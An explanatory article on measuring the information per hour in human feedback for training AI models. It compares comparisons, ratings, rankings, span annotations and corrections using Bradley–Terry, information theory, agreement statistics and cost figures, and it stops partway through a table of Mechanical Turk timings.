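# How much information an hour of human feedback yields: comparisons, ratings and span annotations

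## What kinds of feedback do annotators give, and how does it train a model?

In AI development, human feedback means people's judgements of a model's outputs, which developers use to train the model or measure how good it is. Chatbot developers came to depend on it because most people can recognise a helpful answer, even though nobody can write down a formula for one. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a sample of outputs, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and an algorithm adjusts the main model until the second model predicts favourable judgements of its outputs.

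Annotators are people whom developers pay or recruit to judge a model's outputs. They follow a protocol, which is the full set of questions, answer options and instructions for each item. In some protocols, annotators give simple feedback, a single overall verdict. In others, they give rich feedback, which includes where or why an output is good or bad. Developers learn more about each item from rich feedback, but annotators may get through fewer items in an hour, and developers have to measure which effect is larger.

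### Seven protocols on one example

Suppose a user writes to a chatbot: "My grandmother left me a cast-iron pan covered in rust. How do I get it fit to cook with?" The model produces two answers of about 400 words each. Answer A is friendly and well laid out, but one step is to soak the pan in water overnight, which would make the rust worse. Answer B has every step right, but it opens with a long, unrequested paragraph on the history of cast iron.

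| Protocol | What the annotator hands in |
|---|---|
| Comparison | B is better. |
| Comparison with strength of preference | B is slightly better, on a scale from "A much better" to "B much better". |
| Ranking | After reading two more answers, C and D: B first, then A, D, C. |
| Rating | A gets 3 out of 5, B gets 4. |
| Span annotation | A "bad" mark on A's soaking step (reason: wrong) and another on B's history paragraph (reason: irrelevant). |
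| Written critique | "A is easy to follow, but a night in water will rust the pan again. It should say to dry the iron at once." |
| Correction | A new version of A, in which the soaking step reads "Rinse the pan and dry it straight away on a warm hob." |

Lambert's online textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a 5-point strength scale with a tie in the middle and an 8-point scale from Anthropic's early work, which has no midpoint and so doesn't allow ties. Developers often collect the strength of a preference but use only which answer won. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a chatbot's reply are also a rating, with two points instead of five.

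A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, so a ranking of four contains six. It provides less information than six separate comparisons would, because some of the comparisons follow from others. If an annotator ranks B above A and A above D, then B must also rank above D.

*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) surveys 141 papers and sorts feedback along nine dimensions, a few of which help distinguish the protocols in the table. A comparison judges an answer relative to others, while a rating judges it on its own. Most of the protocols collect feedback on a whole answer, but span annotation collects it on a segment. A correction instructs the model by showing it what to write, whereas every kind of feedback above it in the table only evaluates what the model wrote.

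### From comparisons to a reward model

A reward model is a model that developers train on human judgements to predict how good people would find an output. It takes a prompt and one answer and returns a single number, the reward. Annotators who make comparisons never supply that number. They supply preference pairs, each consisting of two outputs to the same prompt with a label on the better one. The link between pairs and rewards is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians devised in 1952 for ranking things from paired contests. It makes the probability that an annotator prefers A to B a logistic function of the difference in their rewards:

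$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5. Suppose a reward model, partway through training, gives answer A about the pan a reward of 0.4 and answer B a reward of 1.2. B's reward is higher by 0.8. Since e^(−0.8) is 0.449, the predicted probability that an annotator picks B is 1/(1 + 0.449), or 0.69.

The annotator picks B. Training reduces the loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual choice. Here the loss is 0.37, and reducing it moves the two rewards slightly further apart. If the annotator had picked A, the loss would have been 1.17, and training would have pushed the rewards in the opposite direction, a bit more than twice as strongly. Over many thousands of pairs, the rewards settle roughly where the predicted probabilities match how often people choose each response.

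This old formula is still in use. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained eight reward models on 26 million preference pairs using only the Bradley–Terry loss, and its 8-billion-parameter model beat every existing open reward model on seven benchmarks.

The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards, so adding 10 to both changes no prediction. Comparisons alone therefore cannot show whether two answers are both excellent or both useless. Lambert points out that the winner in a preference pair is often just the less incorrect answer. The basic loss also cannot handle ties, so developers who use it drop them. In *SoliReward*, a paper on video generators, Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025) do use ties between good outputs. They pair videos that annotators had passed and count each pair as half a win for each video, which moves the two rewards closer together.

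Once the reward model is trained, the language model writes answers to a large number of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Annotators don't read these answers, so a limited number of human judgements can guide training on far more text than people could read. Any error in the reward model also affects training on all of that text.

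### Ratings, and training without a reward model

Ratings allow a simpler method, regression. The reward model predicts the score itself, and the loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the annotator's score. If the model predicts 3.4 for answer A and the annotator gave it a 3, the loss is 0.4², or 0.16. Unlike a Bradley–Terry reward, the prediction has an absolute meaning. However, it also reflects the annotators' scoring habits. A strict annotator's 3 and a lenient annotator's 4 may express the same opinion, but regression treats them as different. When one person compares two answers, their strictness applies to both and largely cancels out.

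Developers often turn ratings into preference pairs instead. One recipe in Lambert's book pairs the highest-rated answer to a prompt with a random lower-rated one. The *Step-Audio-EditX Technical Report* (2025), on a speech model, describes a stricter filter. Annotators rated 20 candidate outputs from 1 to 5, and the developers kept only pairs more than three points apart, which on whole-number scores means a 5 and a 1. This filter keeps only clear-cut pairs, but it leaves many ratings unused in training.

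Preference pairs can also train the language model itself, with no reward model in between. The standard method is direct preference optimization (DPO). It keeps the Bradley–Terry formula but puts in the place of the reward a quantity that developers can compute from the language model:

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here π(y | x) is the probability the model now assigns to answer y after prompt x, and π_ref is the same probability before this round of training. The constant β controls how far training can move the model from its starting point. Training on the pan example raises the probability of B's text relative to A's.

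Neither formula can take a comment such as "the soaking step is wrong" as input. Rich feedback has to be converted first, and there are several ways to do this. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite each passage that an annotator disliked, and used the versions before and after the rewrite as a preference pair. A correction yields such a pair directly, because the annotator has already written the better version.

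### Reading time and answering time

An annotator's time on an item consists of reading time, spent understanding the item before answering, and answering time. Every protocol involves reading time, but answering time depends on the kind of feedback the protocol requires. Judging the two pan answers, for example, means reading about 800 words. Clicking "B" then takes about a second, while writing a critique could take minutes.

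In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) measured how long annotators spend reading. They blurred the text of 1,000 preference pairs so that 300 participants had to uncover it with the mouse, and recorded where the cursor rested. The average item had 84 words of prompt and 272 words of answers. Participants spent 315 milliseconds per word on the answers when they agreed with one another and 338 when they disagreed, which comes to about a minute and a half for two fairly short answers. Ordinary reading is probably quicker, since some participants complained that the mouse slowed them down.

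The same recordings show that reading and deciding overlap. In 54% of trials, participants returned to a section they had left, most often in the answer they ended up choosing. They also skipped more words towards the ends of answers, and more in the answer they rejected. This skipping may be sensible, since one bad paragraph can settle a comparison. It may also be what survey researchers call satisficing, which means giving an answer that is merely good enough in order to save effort.

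With longer texts, reading takes up more of the total annotation time. CH-Wang and colleagues asked annotators to compare two long answers to a difficult question about a source document. A plain comparison took 419 seconds on average, and the full protocol, in which annotators also marked spans and ticked reasons for each, took 455. They suggest that marking added little time because the comparison already required careful reading and some silent reasoning about what was wrong. If they are right, a further question about a text the annotator has just read takes much less time than the first question about a new text. Researchers express the value of the further question separately, as information gain, which is the expected reduction, in bits, of uncertainty about what people want.

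### Agreement and kappa

Quick answers are of little use if they are close to random. The usual check is agreement, which is how often annotators give the same answer to the same item. The raw percentage overstates how reliable they are, because people who guess will agree some of the time.

Suppose two annotators compare the same 100 pairs. Both choose the first answer on 50 pairs, both choose the second on 20, and they split evenly on the other 30. Raw agreement is 70%. Each of them, however, chose the first answer 65 times. Two people who picked the first answer at that rate with their eyes shut would agree on 0.65 × 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.35 of the pairs, which is 54.5%. Kappa is the share of the remaining distance that the annotators covered:

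$$\kappa = \frac{p_{\text{observed}} - p_{\text{chance}}}{1 - p_{\text{chance}}} = \frac{0.70 - 0.545}{1 - 0.545} = 0.34$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the level of agreement expected by chance. Cohen's kappa is for two annotators, and Fleiss' kappa is for more. Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure, also works when some answers are missing.

Agreement between annotators on AI outputs is moderate at best. CH-Wang and colleagues found a Fleiss' kappa of 0.47 for their comparisons, and de Langis and colleagues found an alpha of 0.25. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025), two annotators compared each of 720 pairs, with "no preference" as a third option. They made the same choice 59% of the time, for a kappa of 0.40.

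Correcting for chance matters most when two protocols offer different numbers of options. Lian and colleagues had five annotators judge videos using both pass-or-fail labels and comparisons. The labels reached 77% raw agreement and a chance-corrected kappa of 0.49, while the comparisons reached 55% and 0.35. By the kappa formula, chance alone would have produced about 55% agreement on the labels and 30% on the comparisons. Agreement is still higher on the labels after the correction, but by a smaller margin.

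Kappa doesn't measure whether the answer annotators agree on is right. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn in *JudgmentBench* that annotators can converge on surface cues that have little to do with quality. A low kappa may also reflect honest differences of taste, such as whether someone enjoys the history of cast iron.

### What people judge in 2025 and 2026, and what it costs

AI judges, language models that developers prompt to compare or score outputs, now supply much of the routine feedback. Their lower price is the obvious reason. Lambert estimates that, as of 2026, one piece of human preference data costs about $1 or more, and sometimes above $10 per prompt, while the same judgement from an AI model costs less than one cent. The argument for still paying people relies on a rule of thumb from the same book, that human data has high noise and low bias, while AI data has low noise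 and high bias. Noise averages out with more annotators, but bias remains when developers query the same AI judge more times.

Studies have found biases in AI judges. For *Judging the Judges* (2026), two people compared 30 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair using headings and bullet points and the other in plain prose. They preferred the formatted version 57% of the time, while four of five AI judges almost always chose it. The sample is tiny, but the gap is wide. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), three annotators gave personalised answers an average score of 3.18, compared with 4.02 from one AI judge.

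Much of the human work now consists of checking and guiding AI judges. In the pipeline of Liu and colleagues, annotators verified a small "gold" set of preference pairs. They could use search engines and AI assistants, but they made the final judgement themselves. AI judges then labelled more pairs, using similar gold examples as a guide, and the pipeline repeatedly selected new pairs like those the reward model had got wrong. The last stage, which expanded the collection to tens of millions of pairs, involved no human annotation. Lambert describes developers sending hard items to people and the rest to AI. People also still provide the ground truth for benchmarks, and according to Lambert, the leading laboratories still regard their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

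Experts provide a growing and costly part of this feedback. For JudgmentBench, practising lawyers made 1,530 comparisons of legal documents and 1,539 scorings against a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached. Yang and colleagues value that time at about $48,500, or roughly $16 per judgement. Much of the work was unpaid, so they based the figure on rates of $1,000 or $125 an hour, depending on the lawyer.

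Reading time accounts for much of the difference in cost between labels. De Langis and colleagues paid participants $3 for a tutorial and ten short comparisons, or 30 cents per comparison. The annotators in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* earned about $18 an hour, and at that wage the 419-second comparison in CH-Wang and colleagues' study would cost about $2.10. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a label on a short TikTok comment cost 8.3 cents.

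These prices are all per judgement, but buyers discard some of the judgements they pay for. Lambert outlines a small contract with a data vendor, about $500,000 over six weeks, in which the buyer should expect to discard a larger share of the early batches. For *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), crowdworkers labelled whether "they" in a sentence was singular or plural, at a nominal price of $40.98 per 100 labels. The researchers still had to pay the workers they excluded as unreliable, so 100 usable labels cost $93.33.

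## How can the information in an hour of annotation be measured?

The calculation includes how much developers learn from a label as well as its cost. This information is measured in bits. One bit settles a question with two equally likely answers, two bits settle a question with four, and each further doubling of the number of answers adds another bit.

### The most an answer can carry

A comparison has two possible outcomes, so it carries at most 1 bit. A rating on a k-point scale carries at most log₂ k bits, which is 2.32 for five points and 3.32 for ten. An annotator who ranks four answers picks one of 24 possible orders, for at most 4.58 bits.

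Annotators reach these ceilings only if they use every option equally often. Suppose they give 40% of answers a 5, 40% a 4, 10% a 3, 5% a 2 and 5% a 1. Even if they make no mistakes, a rating carries 1.82 bits instead of 2.32, because a 4 or a 5 was already likely.

The maximum number of bits a label could carry also overstates how much detailed feedback reveals about what people want. A 400-word answer contains 80,200 stretches of consecutive words, so marking one as bad could in principle carry 16.3 bits, about as much as 16 perfect comparisons. But annotators don't mark spans that precisely. Two annotators who both object to soaking a rusty pan overnight may start their marks three words apart, and that difference is unrelated to what people want.

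### What noise takes away

Annotators also make mistakes. If either answer is equally likely to be the better one, and an annotator picks the better one with probability p, the comparison carries

$$I = 1 - H(p), \qquad H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

H(p) is the entropy, the uncertainty that remains after the annotator has answered. At 75% accuracy, H(p) is 0.81 bits, so the comparison carries 0.19 bits. It carries 0.53 bits at 90% accuracy and 0.03 bits at 60%. When accuracy is near 50%, information grows with the square of the margin above 50%, so an annotator who is right 55% of the time supplies about a quarter as much information as one who is right 60% of the time.

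An hour of comparisons yields little information because reading is slow. Participants in de Langis and colleagues' study took about a minute and a half per comparison, which would allow 40 comparisons an hour, or about 7.5 bits at 75% accuracy. CH-Wang and colleagues measured 419 seconds per comparison for longer texts, which would yield 1.6 bits an hour at the same accuracy.

Ratings need a different formula. Suppose the true quality of answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ_q, and the annotator adds a normally distributed (Gaussian) error with standard deviation σ_e. One rating then carries

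$$I = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\left(1 + \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_e^2}\right)$$

bits, and slightly less once the annotator rounds to a whole number of points. If the errors are as large as the real differences in quality, the result is 0.5 bits. If they are half as large, it is 1.16.

By these formulas, ratings appear to yield more information than comparisons. Suppose the annotator whose errors are as large as the real differences compares two answers by silently scoring both and choosing the higher. They will be right exactly 75% of the time, so their verdict carries 0.19 bits about which answer is better. If they wrote down the two scores instead, those would carry a full bit about the two qualities. The verdict can be derived from the scores, but it isn't enough to recover them.

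Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, point out that this argument assumes people compare items by scoring each one. In six of their seven crowdsourcing tasks, workers' direct comparisons contained fewer errors than comparisons computed from workers' scores. Researchers therefore have to measure the noise in each protocol separately.

### Close pairs and lopsided pairs

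The formula 1 − H(p) measures information about which answer is better. A reward model also needs to learn by how much, and for that statisticians use Fisher information, which measures how precisely data can pin down an unknown number. Here the unknown number is the gap between two rewards in the Bradley–Terry model. One comparison contributes Fisher information of p(1 − p), and after n comparisons of the same pair by different annotators, the standard error of the estimated gap is about

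$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}}$$

| Gap in reward | Chance that the better answer wins | Bits about which is better | Fisher information about the gap | Comparisons needed for a standard error of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 100 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.16 | 0.20 | 127 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.72 | 0.045 | 553 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.94 | 0.007 | 3,760 |

The bits rise down the table while the Fisher information falls. One or two annotators are enough to establish the winner of a lopsided pair, but almost all later annotators give the same verdict whether the gap is 5 or 8, so their verdicts reveal little about its size. A single verdict on a close pair is nearly random, but a 52–48 split among 100 annotators is good evidence that the gap is small. Shah and colleagues prove that the worst-case error in estimating quality from comparisons has no upper limit if the gaps can be arbitrarily large.

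*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) quantifies the same distinction using 31,854 comparisons in which 25 participants judged which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. One choice carried 0.33 bits about which bar was closer, roughly what an annotator with 82% accuracy supplies, and 0.0001 bits about how much closer it was. Response time carried another 0.035 bits about the size of the gap, because participants took an average of 2.2 seconds on ties and 1.4 on the easiest pairs. Developers who record only the choice lose this information. It may be harder to recover when annotators compare long texts, because they spend most of the time reading.

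The participants also differed greatly in the slope linking the gap to their choices, which ranged from 0.45 to 2.70. At a gap of one unit, the least sensitive participant would be right 61% of the time and the most sensitive 94%. Each choice would therefore yield 0.04 bits from the first and 0.66 bits from the second, a difference that few changes of protocol could match.

### How many levels people can tell apart

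Noise also limits how many points on a rating scale are useful. In the 1950s, psychologists studied this with absolute judgement experiments, in which people identify single stimuli from a known set. *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956) reviews these experiments. In one, listeners assigned numerals to tones of different pitch. They never confused two or three tones, rarely confused four, and made many mistakes with fourteen. As the number of tones increased, the information in their answers levelled off at about 2.5 bits, equivalent to identifying about six tones without error.

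The limit was 2.3 bits for loudness, 1.9 for the saltiness of water and 3.25 for the position of a pointer on a line. Across all the qualities that Miller listed, the mean was 2.6 bits, or about 6.5 categories, with a standard deviation of 0.6 bits. In the pointer experiment, observers who could reply with any number from 0 to 100 gave about as much information as those who could reply only with positions that actually occurred. Miller remarked that psychologists had long used seven-point rating scales on the intuition that finer ones add little, and he thought the intuition fairly sound, at least for pitch.

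Later research on questionnaires disagreed about how many categories are useful. *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales* (Preston and Colman, 2000) reports that Garner (1960) put the maximum information at more than 20 categories, while Green and Rao (1970) found little gain beyond six or seven. Miller's and Garner's findings do not necessarily conflict. A capacity of 2.6 bits means that people's answers are as informative as 6.5 perfectly distinct levels, but their judgements are blurred, and rounding a blurred judgement to the nearest of seven points loses a little more information. Preston and Colman had 149 people rate a shop or restaurant on scales of different lengths, and again one to three weeks later. The correlation between the two occasions was lowest for very short scales and differed little among the rest. It was 0.86 for three points, 0.94 for eight and nine,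 and 0.90 for 101.

Chatbot answers differ in many respects at once, so the experiments in which people judged several qualities are closer to annotation. When people judged the position of a dot in a square, their answers carried 4.6 bits of information, compared with 6.5 for two independent judgements of position on a line. Judgements of pitch and loudness together carried 3.1 bits, while the separate figures add up to 4.8. In the most elaborate experiment, listeners rated each tone on six properties, including pitch and loudness, with five levels for each. Perfect ratings would have carried 13.9 bits, and the listeners' ratings carried 7.2. An annotator who scores accuracy, tone and length separately will probably supply more information than one who gives a single overall score, but less than three times as much.

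### Expected information gain

A verdict on two answers about a pan is useful mainly because it helps developers predict verdicts on other answers. What they are after is the reward function, the rule that assigns a value to every possible output, which a reward model tries to approximate. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, who study robots, calculate the expected information gain about that function as follows:

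$$I(\omega; q) = H(q) - \mathbb{E}_{\omega}\left[H(q \mid \omega)\right]$$

Here ω is the unknown reward function and q is the person's answer. H(q) is the uncertainty about that answer, given everything the learner (the program that estimates the reward function) has been trained on so far. The formula subtracts the uncertainty that would remain even if the reward function were known, because people don't always answer the same question the same way.

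Suppose the learner thinks it equally likely that users care most about correctness or about friendliness. An annotator will choose the correct answer, B, with a probability of 90% if correctness matters most and 10% if friendliness does. The learner's uncertainty about the annotator's choice is then 1 bit. Of this, 0.47 bits would remain even if the learner knew which quality mattered most, because the annotator's choice is partly random. The expected information gain about users' priorities is the other 0.53 bits.

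If the pair were instead two almost identical answers, annotators would choose between them at random under either hypothesis. Their choice would still be unpredictable, but only because they waver, so the gain would be zero. The gain would also be zero for a comparison between A and a page of gibberish, because annotators would pick A 99% of the time whichever hypothesis was true.

An older method chose questions only by how unpredictable the answer was. Bıyık and colleagues proved that this method rates a question with identical options as perfect. In their example, a self-driving car that is unsure how fast its owner would like to merge asks whether 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour is better. Researchers use information gain to choose questions because it avoids ones like this.

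### Treating all feedback as choice

The same formula works for any feedback, provided that developers can calculate how probable each possible answer is under each reward function. For a comparison they have Bradley–Terry. For everything else, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, offer a recipe. They treat each piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options C, which the person may never have seen listed. A grounding function ψ then translates each option into the behaviour it stands for, since rewards apply to behaviour and not to, say, sentences. The person chooses option c with probability

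$$P(c) = \frac{e^{\beta R(\psi(c))}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\beta R(\psi(c'))}}$$

where R is the reward and β measures how reliably the person picks the best option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows, they almost always choose the best. Jeon and colleagues derive this formula for a satisficing person, whose choices come within some margin of the best reward on average. The wider the margin, the lower the β. With two options and β = 1, the formula is Bradley–Terry.

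Their examples come from robotics, but most have a counterpart among the protocols for chatbots.

| Feedback | Options the person chose from | What the chosen option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two behaviours shown | Itself |
| Demonstration | Every behaviour the person could have shown | Itself |
| Improvement, like a correction | The original and the improved version | Itself |
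| Reward or punishment, like a thumbs-up or thumbs-down | +1 and −1 | +1 for what the robot did, −1 for what the person had expected |
| Language, like a written critique | Everything the person could have said | A random behaviour that fits the words |
| Credit assignment, like a span annotation | Every segment of a given length | Itself |

The recipe helps explain why rich feedback can carry more information even when annotators give it less accurately. Suppose answer A has four paragraphs, one of them bad, and the learner doesn't know which. An annotator marks the worst paragraph and is right 71% of the time, as the formula predicts if β is 1 and the bad paragraph is 2 points worse than the others. The mark carries 0.68 bits. A comparison that is right 75% of the time carries 0.19 bits, because it rules out only one alternative.

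The weak point is that the learner has to assume which options the annotator chose from. An annotator who marks a bad passage near the top may have chosen it from the whole answer, or only from the half they read closely. If the learner assumes the whole answer, it will count every unmarked passage as better than the marked one, including any the annotator never read. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong guess about the set of options can make the inferred reward worse.

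### The break-even rule

What remains is to divide by time. Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Labels*, define the information rate as the expected number of bits from a question divided by its expected cost. Let the cost be seconds of work, r the reading time, a the answering time for a simple protocol and b the answering time for a rich one. The rich protocol has the higher rate when

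$$\frac{I_{\text{rich}}}{r+b} > \frac{I_{\text{simple}}}{r+a} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \frac{I_{\text{rich}}}{I_{\text{simple}}} > \frac{r+b}{r+a}$$

The threshold depends heavily on reading time, as two invented examples show. If an item takes 400 seconds to read, 20 to answer simply and 55 to answer richly, the threshold is 455/420, or 1.08, so the rich answer needs to carry only 8% more information to break even. If an item takes 5 seconds to read, 3 to answer simply and 38 to answer richly, the extra answering time is still 35 seconds, but the threshold is 43/8, or 5.4. If a simple answer carries 0.19 bits, a rich one needs about 0.2 bits to break even on the long item and just over 1 bit on the short one. CH-Wang and colleagues recorded totals of 455 and 419 seconds, which give a threshold of 1.09.

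*Beyond Labels* includes a case with hardly any reading, in which annotators train a program to sort words into positive and negative. They could label one word, pick and label the most positive or most negative of four words, or rank four words and mark where the positive ones ended. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues timed crowdworkers on each kind of question. They also used existing crowdsourced word scores to simulate annotators, and counted how many questions the program needed to reach 75% accuracy. Multiplying the time per question by the number of questions gives the total time.

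| Question | Most bits possible | Seconds per question | Questions needed | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 1 | 4.4 | 1,310 | 95 minutes |
| Pick one of four and label it | 3 | 6.5 | 468 | 51 minutes |
| Rank four and mark the cut-off | 6.9 | 17.3 | 191 | 55 minutes |

Ranking needed 85% fewer questions than labelling, but picking one word took slightly less time overall than ranking. The ceilings in bits per second predict the total times well. Picking has 2.0 times the ceiling of labelling and was 1.9 times as fast. For ranking, both ratios are 1.7. Real annotators might do worse at ranking than the simulated ones, which don't get bored or lose their place in a list.

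The rule assumes that reading takes the same time under both protocols, but annotators who only have to name a winner may skim. If they spent 250 seconds reading for a plain comparison and 400 seconds reading for span annotation, the threshold in the long-text example would rise from 1.08 to 1.69.

The rule also assumes that information adds up, which is only roughly true of bits. One rating from an annotator whose errors are as large as the real differences carries 0.5 bits, but ten such ratings of the same answer carry 1.73 bits, not 5, because they partly repeat one another. Fisher information does add up across independent judgements, so the rule is exact when researchers use Fisher information instead of bits.

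### How bits can mislead

The same repetition occurs within a single answer. CH-Wang and colleagues obtained 10.4 preference pairs from each fully annotated item, one from the comparison and the rest from rewriting the passages that annotators disliked. A plain comparison gives one pair, so they describe their protocol as more than nine times faster per pair. But if an annotator dislikes chatty writing and marks five chatty sentences, the five marks express one opinion. Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this. If n observations have an average correlation of ρ with one another, they are worth

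$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.2, the 10.4 pairs are worth 3.6. At 0.5 they are worth 1.8, and even at 0.9 they are worth 1.10, which just clears the threshold of 1.09. This is encouraging for span annotation on long texts, though it assumes that a pair made by rewriting one passage is as useful as a pair of whole answers, and the correlations here are invented.

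Some information is also of no use to the learner. An annotator who marks the overnight soak as wrong supplies a fact about rust, which may do little to improve answers about tax returns. In other cases, developers discard the information, as they often do with the strength of a preference. *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation* (2025) reports that several major open projects reduced graded preferences to two or three levels before averaging them. Reducing an 8-point scale to two levels lowers the maximum information per judgment from 3 bits to 1 and wastes any time annotators spent deciding between "better" and "slightly better".

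Systematic bias is the most serious problem, because a measurement in bits doesn't account for it. Suppose annotators' ratings have a random error of 1 point and that they all overrate long answers by 0.3. The expected squared error in the average of n ratings of a long answer is 0.3² + 1/n, which is 0.19 with ten ratings, 0.10 with a hundred and 0.091 with a thousand. The last 900 ratings reduce the error by less than 0.01, while the calculated information keeps growing and the learner becomes very confident in a wrong value. Expected information gain has the same flaw, since it relies on a model of how people answer, and the usual models include random errors but not shared ones. If a rich protocol reduces annotators' preference for long answers by making them justify their verdicts, a measurement in bits won't include that benefit either.

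### Four yardsticks for the same hour

Researchers therefore use other measures too. Each of these can be expressed per hour of annotation.

| Yardstick | What researchers calculate | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Bits | Expected information gain | A model of how people answer |
| Estimation error | Squared distance between estimated and true quality | Items whose true quality is known |
| Reward-model accuracy | Share of new preference pairs that the reward model orders correctly | A trained reward model and fresh human labels |
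| Quality of the trained model | How often people prefer its answers to those of a rival | A full training run for each protocol, then more human judgements |

Estimation error is the easiest measure to convert into time. If annotators spread n ratings evenly over d answers, each answer receives n/d ratings, and the expected squared error in its average is σ²d/n, where σ is the standard deviation of a single rating. Shah and colleagues prove that the error from comparisons scales the same way with n and d, apart from a constant that depends on the noise and on how far apart the items are. In a fixed number of hours, n is inversely proportional to the time per judgement, so the error is proportional to σ² times the time per judgement. A rating protocol that halves σ is therefore worth using if each rating takes less than four times as long. Measuring the error requires items with a known true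 value, which are hard to find. Shah and colleagues used people's ages and the distances between cities, among other things, but there is no equivalent for the helpfulness of a chatbot.

Reward-model accuracy can be measured without knowing the true values, but the test labels contain errors too. If 75% of the labels are right, a perfect reward model scores 75% and one that orders 90% of pairs correctly scores 70%, so the errors shrink a 10-point difference to 5. The test labels are also nearly always comparisons, so when a protocol collects something else, such as where an answer went wrong, the test measures only the information that helps predict which answer wins.

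A reward model can fit its data well and still fail to train a good model. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) simulated six kinds of feedback, including ratings, comparisons, corrections and demonstrations, for ten control tasks such as making a virtual robot walk. The reward models' error on held-out data fell steadily for every kind. Some agents trained with these reward models matched an expert in three of the tasks, but in other tasks the agents did much worse than agents trained on the true reward. Descriptions of groups of similar situations usually did best, though demonstrations did best on a swimming task. Metz and colleagues gave each kind of feedback the same number of items, 10,000, rather than the same number of hours. A person could rate 10,000 short clips much faster than they could demonstrate 10,000 better ones, so the ranking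 might change if it were based on results per hour of annotation.

The quality of the trained model is what developers ultimately care about, and it reflects any bias, repetition and wasted detail in the annotations, but it is slow to measure. When two models are about equally good, measuring the win rate with a standard error of one percentage point takes 2,500 comparisons. At 419 seconds each, that is about 290 hours of annotation, on top of the hours that produced the training data.

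## Does an hour of comparisons tell more than an hour of ratings?

In theory, two ratings contain at least as much information as a comparison, because the scores determine which item is better but can't be recovered from that verdict. More generally, the data processing inequality, a theorem in information theory, states that no calculation on a set of data can add information about the thing the data describe. If a comparison is just a calculation on two ratings, collecting comparisons instead of ratings discards information.

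That "if" is the weak point, because people may not compare two items by silently scoring each one.

### Seven tasks on Mechanical Turk

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested the assumption on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small paid jobs. For each of seven tasks, they recruited 100 workers, paid them 20 cents each, and randomly assigned them to a rating version or a comparison version. In one task, workers with the rating version estimated the distance in miles between two cities, such as San Francisco and Austin, while those with the comparison version saw two pairs of cities and chose the pair that was farther apart.

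To put both versions on the same footing, the researchers turned the ratings into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive items had received the higher number. A tie counted as half an error. Taglines and search results have no correct answers, so for those two tasks "error" means how often workers disagreed with one another. These are the figures that Shah and colleagues published in 2016:

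| Task | Error, comparisons | Error, converted ratings | Median time, comparisons | Median time, ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Spelling mistakes in a paragraph | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
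| Quality of taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

The 2014 preprint has different figures for several tasks. For city distances, it lists 46% error and 305 seconds for ratings, while the published version lists 20% and 144 seconds. Using the preprint's figures would make comparisons look far better.

Comparisons had the lower error in every task except taglines, and workers finished the comparison version sooner in all seven. Some of the gaps in error could be due to chance, such as the one for city distances, which is 3 percentage points with a standard error of about 2.8. In *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions*, Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2020) reanalysed six of the tasks, leaving out the circles, to test whether direct comparisons and converted ratings follow the same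 pattern of wins and losses. They rejected that hypothesis for the six tasks together (p = 0.003), but when they tested each task separately, only ages showed a clear difference. So people probably don't compare items by silently scoring each one, but the evidence for any one task is thin.

### Half the time, half the answers

The times in the table are for a whole task, and the comparison version asked for fewer answers. Sixteen city distances, for example, required sixteen ratings but only eight comparisons. The response totals listed by Rastogi and colleagues show that each worker gave half as many comparisons as ratings in all six tasks they reanalysed. Dividing the median times by the number of answers gives a different result.

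| Task | Comparisons per worker | Ratings per worker | Seconds per comparison | Seconds per rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ages | 5 | 10 | 6.2 | 7.0 |
| City distances | 8 | 16 | 10.5 | 9.0 |
| Spelling mistakes | 4 | 8 | 79 | 66 |
| Piano notes | 5 | 10 | 13.2 | 13.4 |
| Taglines | 5 | 10 | 50 | 34 |
| Search results | 10 | 20 | 10.5 | 9.3 |

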